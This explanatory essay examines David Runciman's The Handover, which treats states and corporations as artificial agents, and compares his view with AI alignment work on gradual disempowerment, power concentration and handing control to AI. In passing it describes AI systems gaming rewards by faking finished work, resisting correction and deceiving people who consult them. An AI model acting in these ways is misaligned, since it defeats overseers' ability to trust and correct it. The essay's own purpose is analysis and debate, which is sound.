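# David Runciman on whether AI will make states and corporations more machine-like

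## Why does Runciman call states and corporations artificial agents?

In *The Handover* (2023), David Runciman, a British historian of political thought, argues that states and corporations are powerful artificial beings that people have shared the world with for centuries. He calls them artificial agents because people make them and they can then take decisions and act in their own right. Some AI systems also fit this description. AI is therefore entering a world that states and corporations already dominate, and Runciman fears that it will replace the people who still work inside them.

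Runciman's interest in states goes back to his doctoral thesis, published in 1997, which has a chapter called *Hobbes and the person of the commonwealth*. "Commonwealth" was the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's word for the state. Runciman turned to AI twenty years later. In December 2017 he gave a talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*, at the big annual meeting of machine-learning researchers now called NeurIPS. Writing about the trip in the London Review of Books the following month, he described corporations as another kind of artificial thinking machine, which takes in information and produces decisions that nobody can reduce to the input of individual people. His example was Uber, which carried on after its founder Travis Kalanick left. In January 2020 he told Azeem Azhar, on the podcast episode *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, that people had already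 lived with artificial decision-making machines for hundreds of years. By the time of *The Handover*, he had shifted his emphasis from thinking to acting because of how he reads Hobbes.

### Hobbes's automaton

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after decades of religious and civil war, to show why people need a single authority that can keep the peace. He opens the book by arguing that if life is only a motion of limbs, then an automaton, a machine such as a watch that moves itself by springs and wheels, has an artificial life. He compares the heart to a spring and the nerves to strings. He then argues that human skill can go further and imitate man himself by creating the state, an "Artificiall Man" that is larger and stronger than the natural one and whose job is to protect him.

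Runciman told the journalist Helen Lewis in a public conversation that he had read *Leviathan* many times before this opening struck him (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023). He takes from it the idea of a mechanism that works no matter who runs it. Hobbes preferred monarchy, though he knew that dynasties produce idiots. On Runciman's reading, an idiot on the throne was still better than an endless, violent quarrel over who should sit there, so the machine had to work with fools in it as well as clever people. The state is impersonal in the sense that it works by offices and rules that do not depend on who holds the office, though it can still be full of people.

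If a state is a machine, "robot" is the wrong word for it, because a robot is a physical object and nobody can touch a state. The giant made of tiny people on the frontispiece of *Leviathan* is only a picture. "Algorithm" fits better. A recipe is an algorithm, and although nobody can eat a recipe, following it produces food. A state might likewise be a procedure that produces safer, healthier and happier people. Runciman doesn't argue against this suggestion, but he moves on to a bolder one and leaves the word "algorithm" out of his final answer, presumably because a procedure can't carry itself out.

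A bolder suggestion is that the state is an AI. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), the historian of science George Dyson argued that Hobbes imagined a diffuse, distributed organism, closer to twenty-first-century computing than to twentieth-century computing. Runciman interprets this as an artificial neural network that combines everyone's thinking. He likes the idea but rejects it, because Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own, any more than he supposes that a watch can think. Hobbes also believed that people in groups are usually stupider than the same people alone.

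Runciman calls the state an "artificial agent" because it can do more than the people who made it, though it doesn't think better than they do. Many people acting together can bring about consequences that no individual could, even when their decision is no wiser than an individual's.

Runciman does not always keep to this. In conversation with Lewis he called Hobbes's state "just a bloody robot" and democracy an algorithm. The reviewer Blake Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, takes the book to be about two "artificial intelligences", the state and the corporation, although Runciman rejects that label for the state in his first chapter. The slip matters because a reader who takes states for AIs will look for evidence that they think, which Runciman's case does not need.

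### Acting without thinking

He separates the two with an exercise from management training. A group has to cross a conference room carpet, which stands for a poisonous river, using pieces of paper as islands. The islands are too far apart for anyone to cross alone, so the members have to form a kind of bridge and help one another over the gaps. They also have to agree on a plan, by debating it, voting on it or obeying whoever takes charge. During the exercise, they make up a collective body and a collective mind.

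In the conference room, deciding and acting depend on each other, but elsewhere one can happen without the other. The slaves who built the pyramids acted as a collective body but had no share in the decisions, and Runciman thinks the migrant workers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar were not much better placed. A team of architects can make decisions together without doing any of the physical work. Machines can also have one ability without the other. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing, while an algorithm can solve a problem without having limbs to act on the answer. Individual human beings are unusual because they can normally do both.

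If action does not require thought, Runciman can maintain that states act and still leave open the old dispute over whether a group can have a mind of its own. He sees good reason to be wary of saying that it can, since people who want to silence a dissenter often announce what the group thinks.

Runciman explains how a state can act, even though every order and signature comes from a human being, through the origin of the word "person" in *persona*, a mask. The actor behind a mask speaks but wants the audience to hear the character, and together actor and mask have a presence that neither has alone. In the vocabulary Runciman takes from Hobbes, an artificial person is a similar entity, which acts under its own name through the human beings who represent it. For example, a country has to honour a treaty even if the minister who signed it leaves office within a week.

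Hobbes scholars have disputed this reading. Fleming (2021), in *The two faces of personhood*, points out that "person" in Hobbes can mean either a representative or whoever is represented, like an estate agent or the agent's client. He argues that Hobbes's state is only ever the one represented, a character rather than an actor, and that theorists who find a corporate agent in *Leviathan* have projected a modern idea on to it. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, says that Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man but never to an artificial person, and that the commonwealth also includes the multitude of actual people.

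If Fleming is right, the mask supports Runciman's argument less than he supposes, because a mask can't act without someone wearing it. His claim about modern states could still hold, but it would have to rest on how those states behave rather than on Hobbes's authority.

### Why Rome was not a robot

Runciman dates the modern state from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth. He does not extend his comparison with machines to earlier institutions, although the Catholic Church is a corporate body two thousand years old and Rome lasted longer than any state that exists today. He flatly denies that ancient Rome was a robot.

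Runciman's main reason is that modern states and corporations can be replicated. Before modern times, people found it very hard to transplant a model of collective life from one place to another. The modern forms come with something like a blueprint, which has worked in very different conditions. He argues that Denmark and South Korea must share something of this sort for both to be so prosperous, since they have little else in common. These organisations resemble robots because they can work regardless of the people and places they have to work with.

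Futurists use "the Singularity" to mean a point at which advances in technology change what it is to be human. Runciman argues that this has already happened once, when the spread of modern states and corporations transformed human life. He calls that change the First Singularity. After millennia of near stagnation, economies grew rapidly, life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure were no longer limited to an elite. He acknowledges that the change has many other names and explanations, including the Industrial Revolution, capitalism and luck, and he claims only that states and corporations "facilitated" it. The Second Singularity is his name for the comparable transformation that AI may bring.

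The earlier change also made the later one possible, because people could build thinking machines only with the power of states and corporations. Runciman reminded Lewis that the internet, which people in Silicon Valley like to credit to lone entrepreneurs, began with the American military.

In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Oliver Eagleton (2023), an editor at the *New Left Review*, challenges Runciman's argument about replicability. He objects that feudalism took hold across large parts of the world, and that the British and Bolivian states are surely related by more than copying. To understand either state, he says, one has to study the conflicts and revolutions that formed it. Runciman can answer the point about Bolivia. He grants that no two states are identical, and he warns that many people have underestimated how hard it is to transplant institutions because it looks easy.

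Runciman does not answer the point about feudalism in his introduction. If a pre-modern order could spread so widely, replicability does not separate the modern state from its forebears as clearly as he wants. Impersonality would probably serve him better, because feudal lordship depended on ties between particular people and a civil service does not. Two rich countries also do not prove much by themselves. A fair test of the blueprint would include the places that adopted similar constitutions and company law and stayed poor.

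### Does the comparison hold?

Eagleton's more damaging complaint is that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as if it meant "collective". As a result, Eagleton writes, any rational, communal organisation comes out as "inhuman" and only the isolated individual seems real. Some of Runciman's sentences support this. He describes groups in general as resembling "other artificial versions of human beings", and by that standard even a small group of trainees would count as artificial.

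Still, Runciman's remarks provide enough for a definition. He notes that "made not born" was the standard way of saying what set automata apart. Bryan Appleyard's review, *Leviathan 2.0* (2023) in Engelsberg Ideas, also quotes him as saying that people believe in the state because of an organisation that lets it work as efficiently as a machine. Together, these remarks imply that an artificial agent is something that people construct, that runs on rules, and that they go on treating as real because it works. A crowd meets none of those conditions. Eagleton himself quotes Runciman as saying that crowds "form and disperse naturally", like groups of animals or rainstorms. Runciman therefore regards at least one kind of collective as natural, so "artificial" and "collective" cannot be synonyms for him, however much he blurs them.

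The inference from "artificial" to "inhuman" is weaker. Runciman suggests that states, corporations and AIs may have more in common with each other than with human beings, and stresses that they lack a conscience, a heart or a soul. But a state's officials do have consciences, and he concedes that states and corporations have never been entirely free of their human make-up.

Two years before *The Handover* came out, Runciman drew a more hopeful lesson from Hobbes. In a May 2021 lecture on the political theorist Hannah Arendt, which a listener transcribed in *if the state is an artificial version of us* (2022), he objected to what he took to be her assumption that a mechanical state must side with the other machines. He said that Hobbes's state was "more than a machine", that people had built it to resemble them, and that it might be the only instrument they have for taking on the robots.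 *The Handover* leaves open whether an artificial state will side with people or with machines, as Runciman ends the introduction by asking which kind of artificial being gives people the best chance of remaining themselves.

Paschal Donohoe, a minister in the Irish government when he reviewed the book for the *Irish Times*, doubts that states and corporations are separate agents that could take sides. In *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover*, he objects that they do not have a life of their own, because they do not exist independently of voters or shareholders. He thinks the argument deserved more effort.

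Runciman considers the objection that states and corporations are "just an extension of us". He replies that nobody can explain how they work, or how they became so dominant, without granting them qualities that do not reduce to the thoughts and actions of their members. On its own, this is closer to an assertion than an argument, but examples support it. A company's contracts stay in force after its shareholders sell, and so do a state's debts after its voters die. Donohoe is right that a state needs people, but Runciman's claim is that it doesn't need any particular people. Nor does depending on parts distinguish states from computers, since, as Runciman points out, "the cloud" is only a large amount of someone else's hardware.

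One of Runciman's own examples both supports and weakens his comparison of corporations to machines. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman told Lewis that this was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT. Even if Altman were the smartest man in the world, a majority of the six-member board could remove him because the company's structure allowed it. But OpenAI took him back within days, after most of its staff threatened to leave. Voters, shareholders and employees can refuse to go along, which servers cannot do, so it is not enough to reply that every machine has parts.

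Donohoe also notes that corporations depend on a legal framework that states create, which leaves little doubt that states are more powerful, even though corporations can act in their own right. Runciman agrees. As he reminded Lewis, the US Treasury killed Libra, the currency Mark Zuckerberg proposed. No company has an army, either.

Some social scientists agree that AI resembles older institutions but would not call either an agent. They class large AI models with markets and bureaucracies as social technologies, which let large numbers of strangers coordinate. All of these work by reducing a complicated world to manageable summaries, such as prices, official statistics or the patterns inside a language model. Like Runciman, they place a Singularity in the past, in the Industrial Revolution, but they deny that any of these technologies has intentions. People have long talked about nations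 and markets as if they were single beings with goals, and these social scientists think that describing AI as a self-motivated agent repeats the error. They think it is more useful to ask what a given summary leaves out, and who gains or loses by the omission.

Runciman could accept much of this. He says that action does not require thought, so he need not worry that a ministry has no intentions. But if a thermostat acts too, acting does little to set states and corporations apart. To distinguish them from thermostats, he has to show that they decide things as well as cause them, and explain what a decision is when the thing deciding may have no mind. In his introduction, Runciman wonders whether the extra ingredient is a mind, a will or "a big, clunking fist", but does not choose among them.

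Runciman does have a practical reason for calling states and corporations agents. He warns that people who see only themselves in these bodies risk failing to hold them responsible for their choices. Donohoe quotes him as saying that collective agencies able to take decisions "and carry responsibility for those decisions" have made the modern world possible. This counts against the social-technology view, at least for states and companies, because they can break promises and owe debts, which a price cannot do. A company can do so even if, as the eighteenth-century jurist Edward Thurlow complained in a remark that Runciman quoted in the London Review of Books, it has no body to punish and no soul to condemn. But this is agency in a legal and moral sense, and it fits states and corporations much better than it fits AI, since anyone harmed by a language model still has to sue the company that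 runs it.

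## Why does he fear that AI will make them less human?

States and corporations have always needed people to run them. In his introduction, Runciman writes that they have never fully shaken off their "human origins and make-up", though thinking machines may change this. He asks what would happen if the state combined its power with the computer's in ways people cannot control, and adds that this may already be happening.

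Runciman understands why people measure AI against human intelligence, but he thinks how it will interact with states and corporations is an "equally pressing question". *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, the New Yorker's review of his book, goes further and calls the rapport between machines and other machines "the more relevant prospect for unease". Runciman comes close to that view when he writes that these relationships "will decide our fate".

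He expects states and corporations to fight over the benefits of AI, but he also wonders whether they might cooperate with it and disregard human beings. Competition may not be safer, even though rivals can hold each other back. In nuclear deterrence, his own best example, rivalry gives each side a reason to remove people from its decisions.

### What else goes when human error goes

Runciman told Helen Lewis that AI appeals to states and corporations because it is efficient, by which they mean that it strips out human error. A clerk in a benefits office, for example, might sometimes misread a form, and software that never does so is an improvement. But the same clerk might also notice that the rules are about to cut off a family who plainly need help, and hold the file back or refuse to sign it. A manager who judges the office by how closely it follows procedure will count the misreading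 and the refusal as the same kind of fault, and replacing the clerk with software removes both. The family also loses a person they could have complained about and a tribunal could have questioned.

Runciman talks about qualms when discussing nuclear weapons. Eagleton quotes him as listing "worse accountability" among the drawbacks of giving AI more political power. In the introduction, Runciman imagines someone being told that "the computer says no, so be quiet", and warns that the people who control a machine can use it to silence others even if the machine has no intentions.

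He comes closest to connecting the steps when he talks about money. In his conversation with Lewis, he said that Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, wants a cryptocurrency "incorruptible by human, not just error, but volition", because Thiel thinks human beings corrupt ordinary money. The downside, Lewis said, was that when crypto ventures failed, their customers had no deposit protection and nobody to rescue them.

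Still, an office could use software to catch misreadings and leave the clerk free to hold a file back. Runciman therefore needs a reason why institutions would not stop there. One is that a clerk who only makes exceptions must still be paid, though competition may be a stronger reason.

### A game of chicken

In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Runciman told Lewis that mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked, is a game of this kind. The numbers below are illustrative and are not Runciman's. Each cell shows what A gets, then what B gets.

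| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives on** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

If A expects B to swerve, A does better by driving on. If A expects B to drive on, A does better by swerving, because losing 1 is much better than losing 100. Each driver therefore wants the other to believe that he will not swerve. This is hard for a human to prove, since anyone might lose his nerve at the last moment. But if A throws his steering wheel out of the window where B can see it, B has to choose between −1 and −100, so he swerves.

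Runciman thinks that putting a machine in control of launching weapons would have the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because "the robot won't have qualms". He said that China was investing heavily in AI weapons for this reason. In a crisis over Taiwan, each side would want to signal that it had fewer humans involved in its decisions than the other. But if both sides succeed, neither can swerve, and they crash.

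The numbers support his account of why a country would want to automate first, but not the idea of a race. Suppose that human leaders on both sides would swerve, and that A puts the chance that B has already automated at *p*. A's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*, if it automates, and −*p* if it keeps its humans. Automating is better only when *p* is below 1 in 100, so A should automate only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that B has kept its humans. In an ordinary arms race, one side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more, but here a country that sees its rival automate has an overwhelming reason to keep its own humans.

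The danger is greatest if both sides automate at about the same time, or in secret, or if one doesn't believe the other's machine is beyond recall. The table also leaves out false alarms, which could set off an automated system when nobody has attacked.

Lewis brought up an old thought experiment that she said was meant to humanise the process of launching a nuclear weapon. The codes would be inside the body of a bodyguard who follows the president everywhere, and the president would have to cut them out of him before launching a weapon that would kill thousands of people. Runciman asked whether she thought Donald Trump wouldn't do it. His joke has a serious point, because keeping a human being in the process only helps if that person has qualms.

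### Who controls a nuclear launch?

A year after that conversation, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the warning and communications systems that tell a leader whether an attack is happening.

The UN General Assembly took up those systems on 1 December 2025. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to a United Nations press release, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. Such resolutions are not binding, and every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against this one, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from RSIS, a school of international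 studies in Singapore.

The United States was among those that voted against the resolution. It may have done so because it opposes UN oversight, not because it wants to keep the option of automating launch decisions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" for the technology.

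Trump and Xi returned to the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control" and could describe an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise treats human launch authority as a broad political principle that governments must still turn into operational safeguards.

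On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB.

Washington and Beijing have publicly signalled the opposite of what Runciman expected, which counts against his claim that each wants to advertise how few humans it has. Their statements are much weaker evidence that people will stay in control, because such a promise is easy to make and neither government can readily inspect the other's command system.

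### Companies that need fewer people

Runciman thinks states and corporations escape control in different ways. *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* quotes a passage in which he compares states to machines that people cannot switch off, because they have come to depend on them or cannot find the switch. Corporations, in his comparison, are more like machines that replicate themselves until nobody can regulate them. He also warns that corporations' independence can damage social stability "by allowing those making the money to make their own rules".

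AI could plausibly make this worse. Registering a company is easy, but until now someone has had to do its work. If software did the work, one person could run a thousand companies, and regulators would have trouble keeping up. Employees would also have less power over such companies, because a company with hardly any staff could not have a staff revolt like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI.

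Technology companies had already begun to depend less on particular people before AI could replace many of them. Runciman told Lewis that these companies start with rule-breaking founders and end up with dull managers, as when Tim Cook succeeded Steve Jobs at Apple, because there is strength in an organisation that runs on rules. He was not sure whether Elon Musk would be an exception. Apple had become less personal under Cook, but it was still made up of many thousands of human employees.

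### Impersonal is not the same as unpeopled

The same distinction explains why Runciman does not contradict himself when he worries about both personal rule and a state with fewer people in it. He praises the American state as "an impersonal machine" through which presidents come and go, and he says that Trump is dangerous because he is "hyperpersonalizing" it.

A tax office with hundreds of inspectors is impersonal if any trained inspector would treat the same return the same way, but it is unpeopled only if it has no inspectors at all. Runciman did not put it like this to Lewis, but his position depends on the distinction, which fits his description of civil servants as the people who keep the machine of the modern state going.

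Those people also help to keep the state impersonal. A new president can issue sweeping orders, but they often have no real effect until public servants change what they do. *AI and Civil Service Purges*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, compares the number and continuity of these officials to ballast. If AI replaced them widely, a leader could single-handedly change the whole government's behaviour at once. Trump's purge of the civil service might then be the last time a president had to replace officials to get his way.

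If this is right, a state without human officials could be the most personal kind of state, since it would carry out one person's will with no one in between. Hobbes's state could survive a foolish ruler partly because other people had to carry out the ruler's orders. But much depends on who can change the software's instructions. If changing them took an act of parliament, the software might be a better check on a bad leader than frightened officials would be.

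Runciman's fear requires only that software become good and cheap enough for a ministry to stop hiring. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which classes AI with markets and bureaucracies, is sceptical of stories about "omniscient bureaucracies of terror or wonder", but his fear does not depend on omniscience.

He also sees faults in the human parts of a state. According to Eagleton, Runciman hopes that AI will take over tedious jobs and free people to work in education and health care. But he warns that politics stands in the way, since it is "rooted in the human dimension of the state" and suffers from its short-sightedness and divisions. The people he wants to keep as a check on the state are therefore also a source of its bad decisions, so any remedy is a compromise.

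### Keeping answers apart from decisions

One of Runciman's few prescriptions is to distinguish machines that give answers from machines that make decisions. His model for the second kind is Hobbes's state, which he calls "a decision-making mechanism, like a set of dice", in contrast to a smartphone, which solves problems. Dice cannot show whether something is true, but they can settle a dispute when people need an outcome and cannot agree on one. A state can also settle disputes, and it can force people to accept the result. Even if AI becomes very good at solving problems, it does not follow that anyone should give it the power to make decisions that bind people.

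Runciman would let a machine help answer whether an object on the radar is a missile, but would keep it away from the decision whether to fire back. However, a president with only a few minutes to respond may have nothing to go on except the machine's answer. The review *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines* similarly objects that the line between an answer and a decision is blurry and that one can quickly lead to the other. It also points out that an AI could deceive the people who consult it.

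The distinction is probably worth keeping anyway, but it needs rules that give the person who decides time to think, a source of information other than the machine, and the authority to say no without being punished.

In Eagleton's account, Runciman also describes a trade-off. Giving AI more political power would produce "better answers" but make government less accountable and less humane, while giving the public a larger part in decisions would have the opposite effects.

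That last drawback is less certain than it sounds. Runciman concedes that the British public was right to doubt that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but adds that the wider consequences of the Iraq war were not simply a factual question of that kind. Eagleton takes this to mean that Runciman would rather leave momentous decisions to the state. But if such a decision is not mainly a matter of fact, being good with facts does not especially qualify a machine to make it either.

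### Redesigning institutions and picking sides

When an audience member asked whether AI was good or bad, Runciman replied that it was both, and that the outcome would depend on how people designed the institutions that control it. He gave climate change as an example. By one rough estimate, 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions. It is very hard to change the habits of billions of people, but Runciman thinks it is not hard to rewire 100 corporations, "just very, very political".

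He gave similar advice on nuclear war, saying that voters should not elect Trump but should also change the infrastructure that turns a president's order into a launch. Lewis suggested that nuclear weapons treaties could serve as a model for AI.

Most of the difficulty here is political. The companies that would need rewiring can lobby against it, and in a game of chicken neither government wants to be the only one that has promised to swerve. The political theorist Lea Ypi raised a different challenge to Runciman in a podcast discussion of the book. She pointed out that today's states and corporations are not the only possible forms of collective life, so people need not limit themselves to repairing them.

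Runciman says in his introduction that people will have to decide "what kind of artificiality we can live with" and pick sides. He does not think they can simply prefer the human to the artificial. He seems to side with the state, at least a democratic one, because voters can change its government and it still has the army and the currency. But he does not want it to win outright. He borrows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which citizens are free and secure only while states and corporations balance each other. When states fail they become exploitative and corrupt, so a state that had absorbed its corporations would be a poor ally.

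Siding with the state is also risky because the state is itself built as a machine. The Economist's *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, which starts from the same reading of Hobbes, warns that such a state might prove weaker than more ruthless and less human creatures, or might come to resemble the things it was supposed to regulate. AI makes it harder to avoid both dangers. A government that replaces its officials to keep up with an automated company or a rival power loses the people who made it worth siding with. Keeping them will sometimes make it slower, but that is less of a disadvantage if its rivals have agreed to keep theirs.

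## How does this differ from the usual account of the alignment problem?

The usual account starts with the AI system itself. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn to pursue something they did not intend. For example, a system that is rewarded whenever a report looks finished may learn to write convincing reports and skip the work. That is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system more capable than any human might successfully resist correction. The alignment problem is how to make an AI pursue what people want it to, so researchers try to shape its goals and check what they are.

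Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give one of the bleakest versions in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. They argue that an AI far better than people at science, business and war would very likely have the wrong goals, and they expect that building one with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction.

Runciman begins his book with a similar fear, asking whether machines much smarter than people will "still want to do our bidding", or care about people at all. He then applies the same fear to states and corporations. He writes that if the world ends in war or environmental ruin, "it won't really be us who did it".

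### Who loses control of what?

Runciman told Helen Lewis that people who study existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity, worry mainly about killer robots, catastrophic climate change, nuclear war, and a biological attack or accident. He thinks states and corporations control all four. If any of these risks, including killer robots, does kill everyone, he said, it will be because people lost control of their "political and economic machines".

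Suppose a health insurer buys an AI to assess claims and tells it to pay out as little as the law allows. The AI does so without lying or seeking power, and its makers have no complaint. On the usual account, nothing has gone wrong with the AI. Runciman would worry about the insurer, which can now pursue an old aim with fewer employees who might object. Retraining the AI would not help unless someone could also change what the company wants from it, perhaps by changing the law or the directors' duties. Runciman therefore proposes redesigning institutions.

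Alignment researchers acknowledge such problems. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, says that parts of the problem beyond the technical level are "also crucially important", but concentrates on the technical part. Some writers on AI safety examine the problems that would remain if the technical part were solved. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. It still estimates about a 23 per cent chance, on those assumptions, that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future.

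That figure rests largely on gut estimates, as nonplus says, but the reasoning behind it is relevant to Runciman's argument. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while the routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, because, nonplus says, a government can notice when a company is gaining too much power and step in. Runciman also thinks that states are stronger than corporations. He shares nonplus's fear that a few people could take control of the machine, but he also fears that it could end up with nobody controlling it any longer.

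However, his claim about the four risks is too simple. A handful of people could release a dangerous virus without a state or a company behind them. Even where the danger does lie with an institution, that does not explain how the disaster would happen. A government could lose a nuclear war because its command system was badly designed, or because its leader made a terrible choice despite a good system.

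### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Runciman's example of an institution that mattered more than the people in it was OpenAI, which he called "a slightly weird robotic organization". He was speaking to Lewis a few days after the board dismissed Sam Altman and before the company took him back. He said that very clever people were building very clever machines, but that the internal structures of the organisations between them mattered just as much as the algorithms and the human brains.

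Lewis explained that OpenAI's board was odd. The company began as a nonprofit and later added a profit-making division, but its directors were there to guard the integrity of the product rather than to maximise shareholder value. They were also there, although people seldom said so aloud, to make sure the product didn't kill everyone. Runciman added that three of the six directors were affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members fear AI.

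The board was therefore an attempt at the kind of remedy Runciman recommends. OpenAI's founders tried to make AI safer by changing who could give orders to the company that built it. The design worked for a weekend, until the staff revolt, helped by a job offer from Microsoft, a major investor, brought Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

Altman's return weakens the example in one way, because it showed that the staff and the investors could override the company's rules, which Runciman had thought decisive. But it also strengthens the example, because Altman owed his win to the large commercial organisation that had grown up around him, whose people had money and careers at stake, rather than to his own genius. A few directors with unusual duties could not restrain that organisation, which is close to what Runciman says about corporations in general.

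The episode is more awkward for his remedy, because anyone who redesigns an AI company has to change what its employees and investors stand to gain as well as what its charter allows. But it is not a clean test of a safety board. The directors' stated reason for firing Altman at the time was that he had not been consistently candid with them, not that OpenAI's technology was unsafe.

### When institutions stop needing people

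The closest argument to Runciman's within AI safety is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), where Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power. *The Handover* came out more than a year earlier, but the resemblance is not evidence that it influenced them.

They begin by asking why these large systems serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems run on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight for it, and most of the population to obey its laws without being forced. People can easily overlook how much this need protects them, because nobody has lived in a society without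 it.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper and is a former team leader at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that states in the West have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and richer economies, and that moral enlightenment had little to do with it.

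Some invented numbers show how this could change. Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on workers, and spending 5 on schools makes workers 10 per cent more productive. Tax revenue rises by 8, more than the schools cost. Now suppose AI does most of the work and only 10 of the 100 comes from workers. The same schools still cost 5 but bring in only 1. The government no longer has a financial reason to fund them, and may keep doing so only because voters insist.

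Governments funded by oil are already in something like this position, and many of them are unaccountable. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But unlike the state Kulveit and colleagues describe, Norway still needs its people to staff the hospitals and defend the border.

They go on to argue that the process would be hard to stop. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose both kinds of influence. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more efficiently. Each system also affects the others. If voters ask the state to protect their jobs, companies that gain from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion, and success makes them richer still. In the end people might be unable to command resources or influence events, or perhaps even to feed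 themselves.

Aligned AI would not by itself prevent this, because every system could be doing exactly what its user asked. A company wants to undercut its rivals, so it tells its AI to cut costs, and the AI replaces the staff. Rivals that keep their staff then lose customers to it. Together, such requests could produce a society in which people do not count, even though no one asked for that. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight and then find that they cannot deliver it, whichever party is in power.

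Some AI safety researchers reply that people with loyal and wise AI advisers would see the danger coming and ask how to avoid it. This is a good answer to the worry that people will drift into disempowerment without noticing. It is a weaker answer to the problem of competition, because a manager can get excellent advice about where an industry is heading and still be unable to leave the race on their own.

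Wiblin's harder objection was that if people own all the AIs, the profits flow back to them and they end up richer than ever. Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings likewise began with absolute power and ended as figureheads. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small rent for ever.

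The historical comparison is incomplete, because the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats wanted wealth and power for themselves, whereas aligned AIs, by assumption, want only what their users want. Runciman's argument can help to complete it, because the rival claimant could be a corporation instead of the AI. The corporation could keep trying to grow after it no longer needs workers, with shareholders who own it much as a constitutional monarch owns the royal palaces.

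Runciman worries mostly about the people inside states and corporations, while Kulveit and colleagues also consider the taxpayers, customers and soldiers on whom these institutions depend. A state could keep all its human civil servants and still stop needing its citizens, so keeping people inside the institutions would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the loss of human influence could be permanent and could lead to extinction, where Runciman mostly raises questions about how AI and the state might combine. His narrower focus has a practical advantage, because a state can sign a treaty and a court can fine a company, but "the economy" and "culture" can't sign treaties or be fined.

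Both arguments depend on AI replacing people very widely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they both assume uninterrupted technological progress. The upheaval they predict might interrupt that progress, if unemployed customers stop buying or angry voters close the data centres. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI as a social technology, argue that even an AI with human-level general intelligence would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible. Still, people can lose bargaining power before an institution replaces all of them, because a strike is much less of a threat when software can do half the work.

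In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore uses "artificial state" to mean the digital communication infrastructure through which governments and companies "automate and ultimately control public discourse" (quoted in Finn, 2026, *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*). Her artificial state is therefore a recent addition to democratic politics that people could remove, whereas for Runciman the modern state has been artificial from the start.

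### Should machines run the state?

In his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends something close to what Runciman fears. According to Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AI should rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, from "handoverism", which puts human interests first but holds that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible. One of his proposals is called "President Claude", after Anthropic's AI model. In his most ambitious proposal, which Zhou quotes in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), people would ask a godlike and benevolent AI to "arrange the universe as you see fit".

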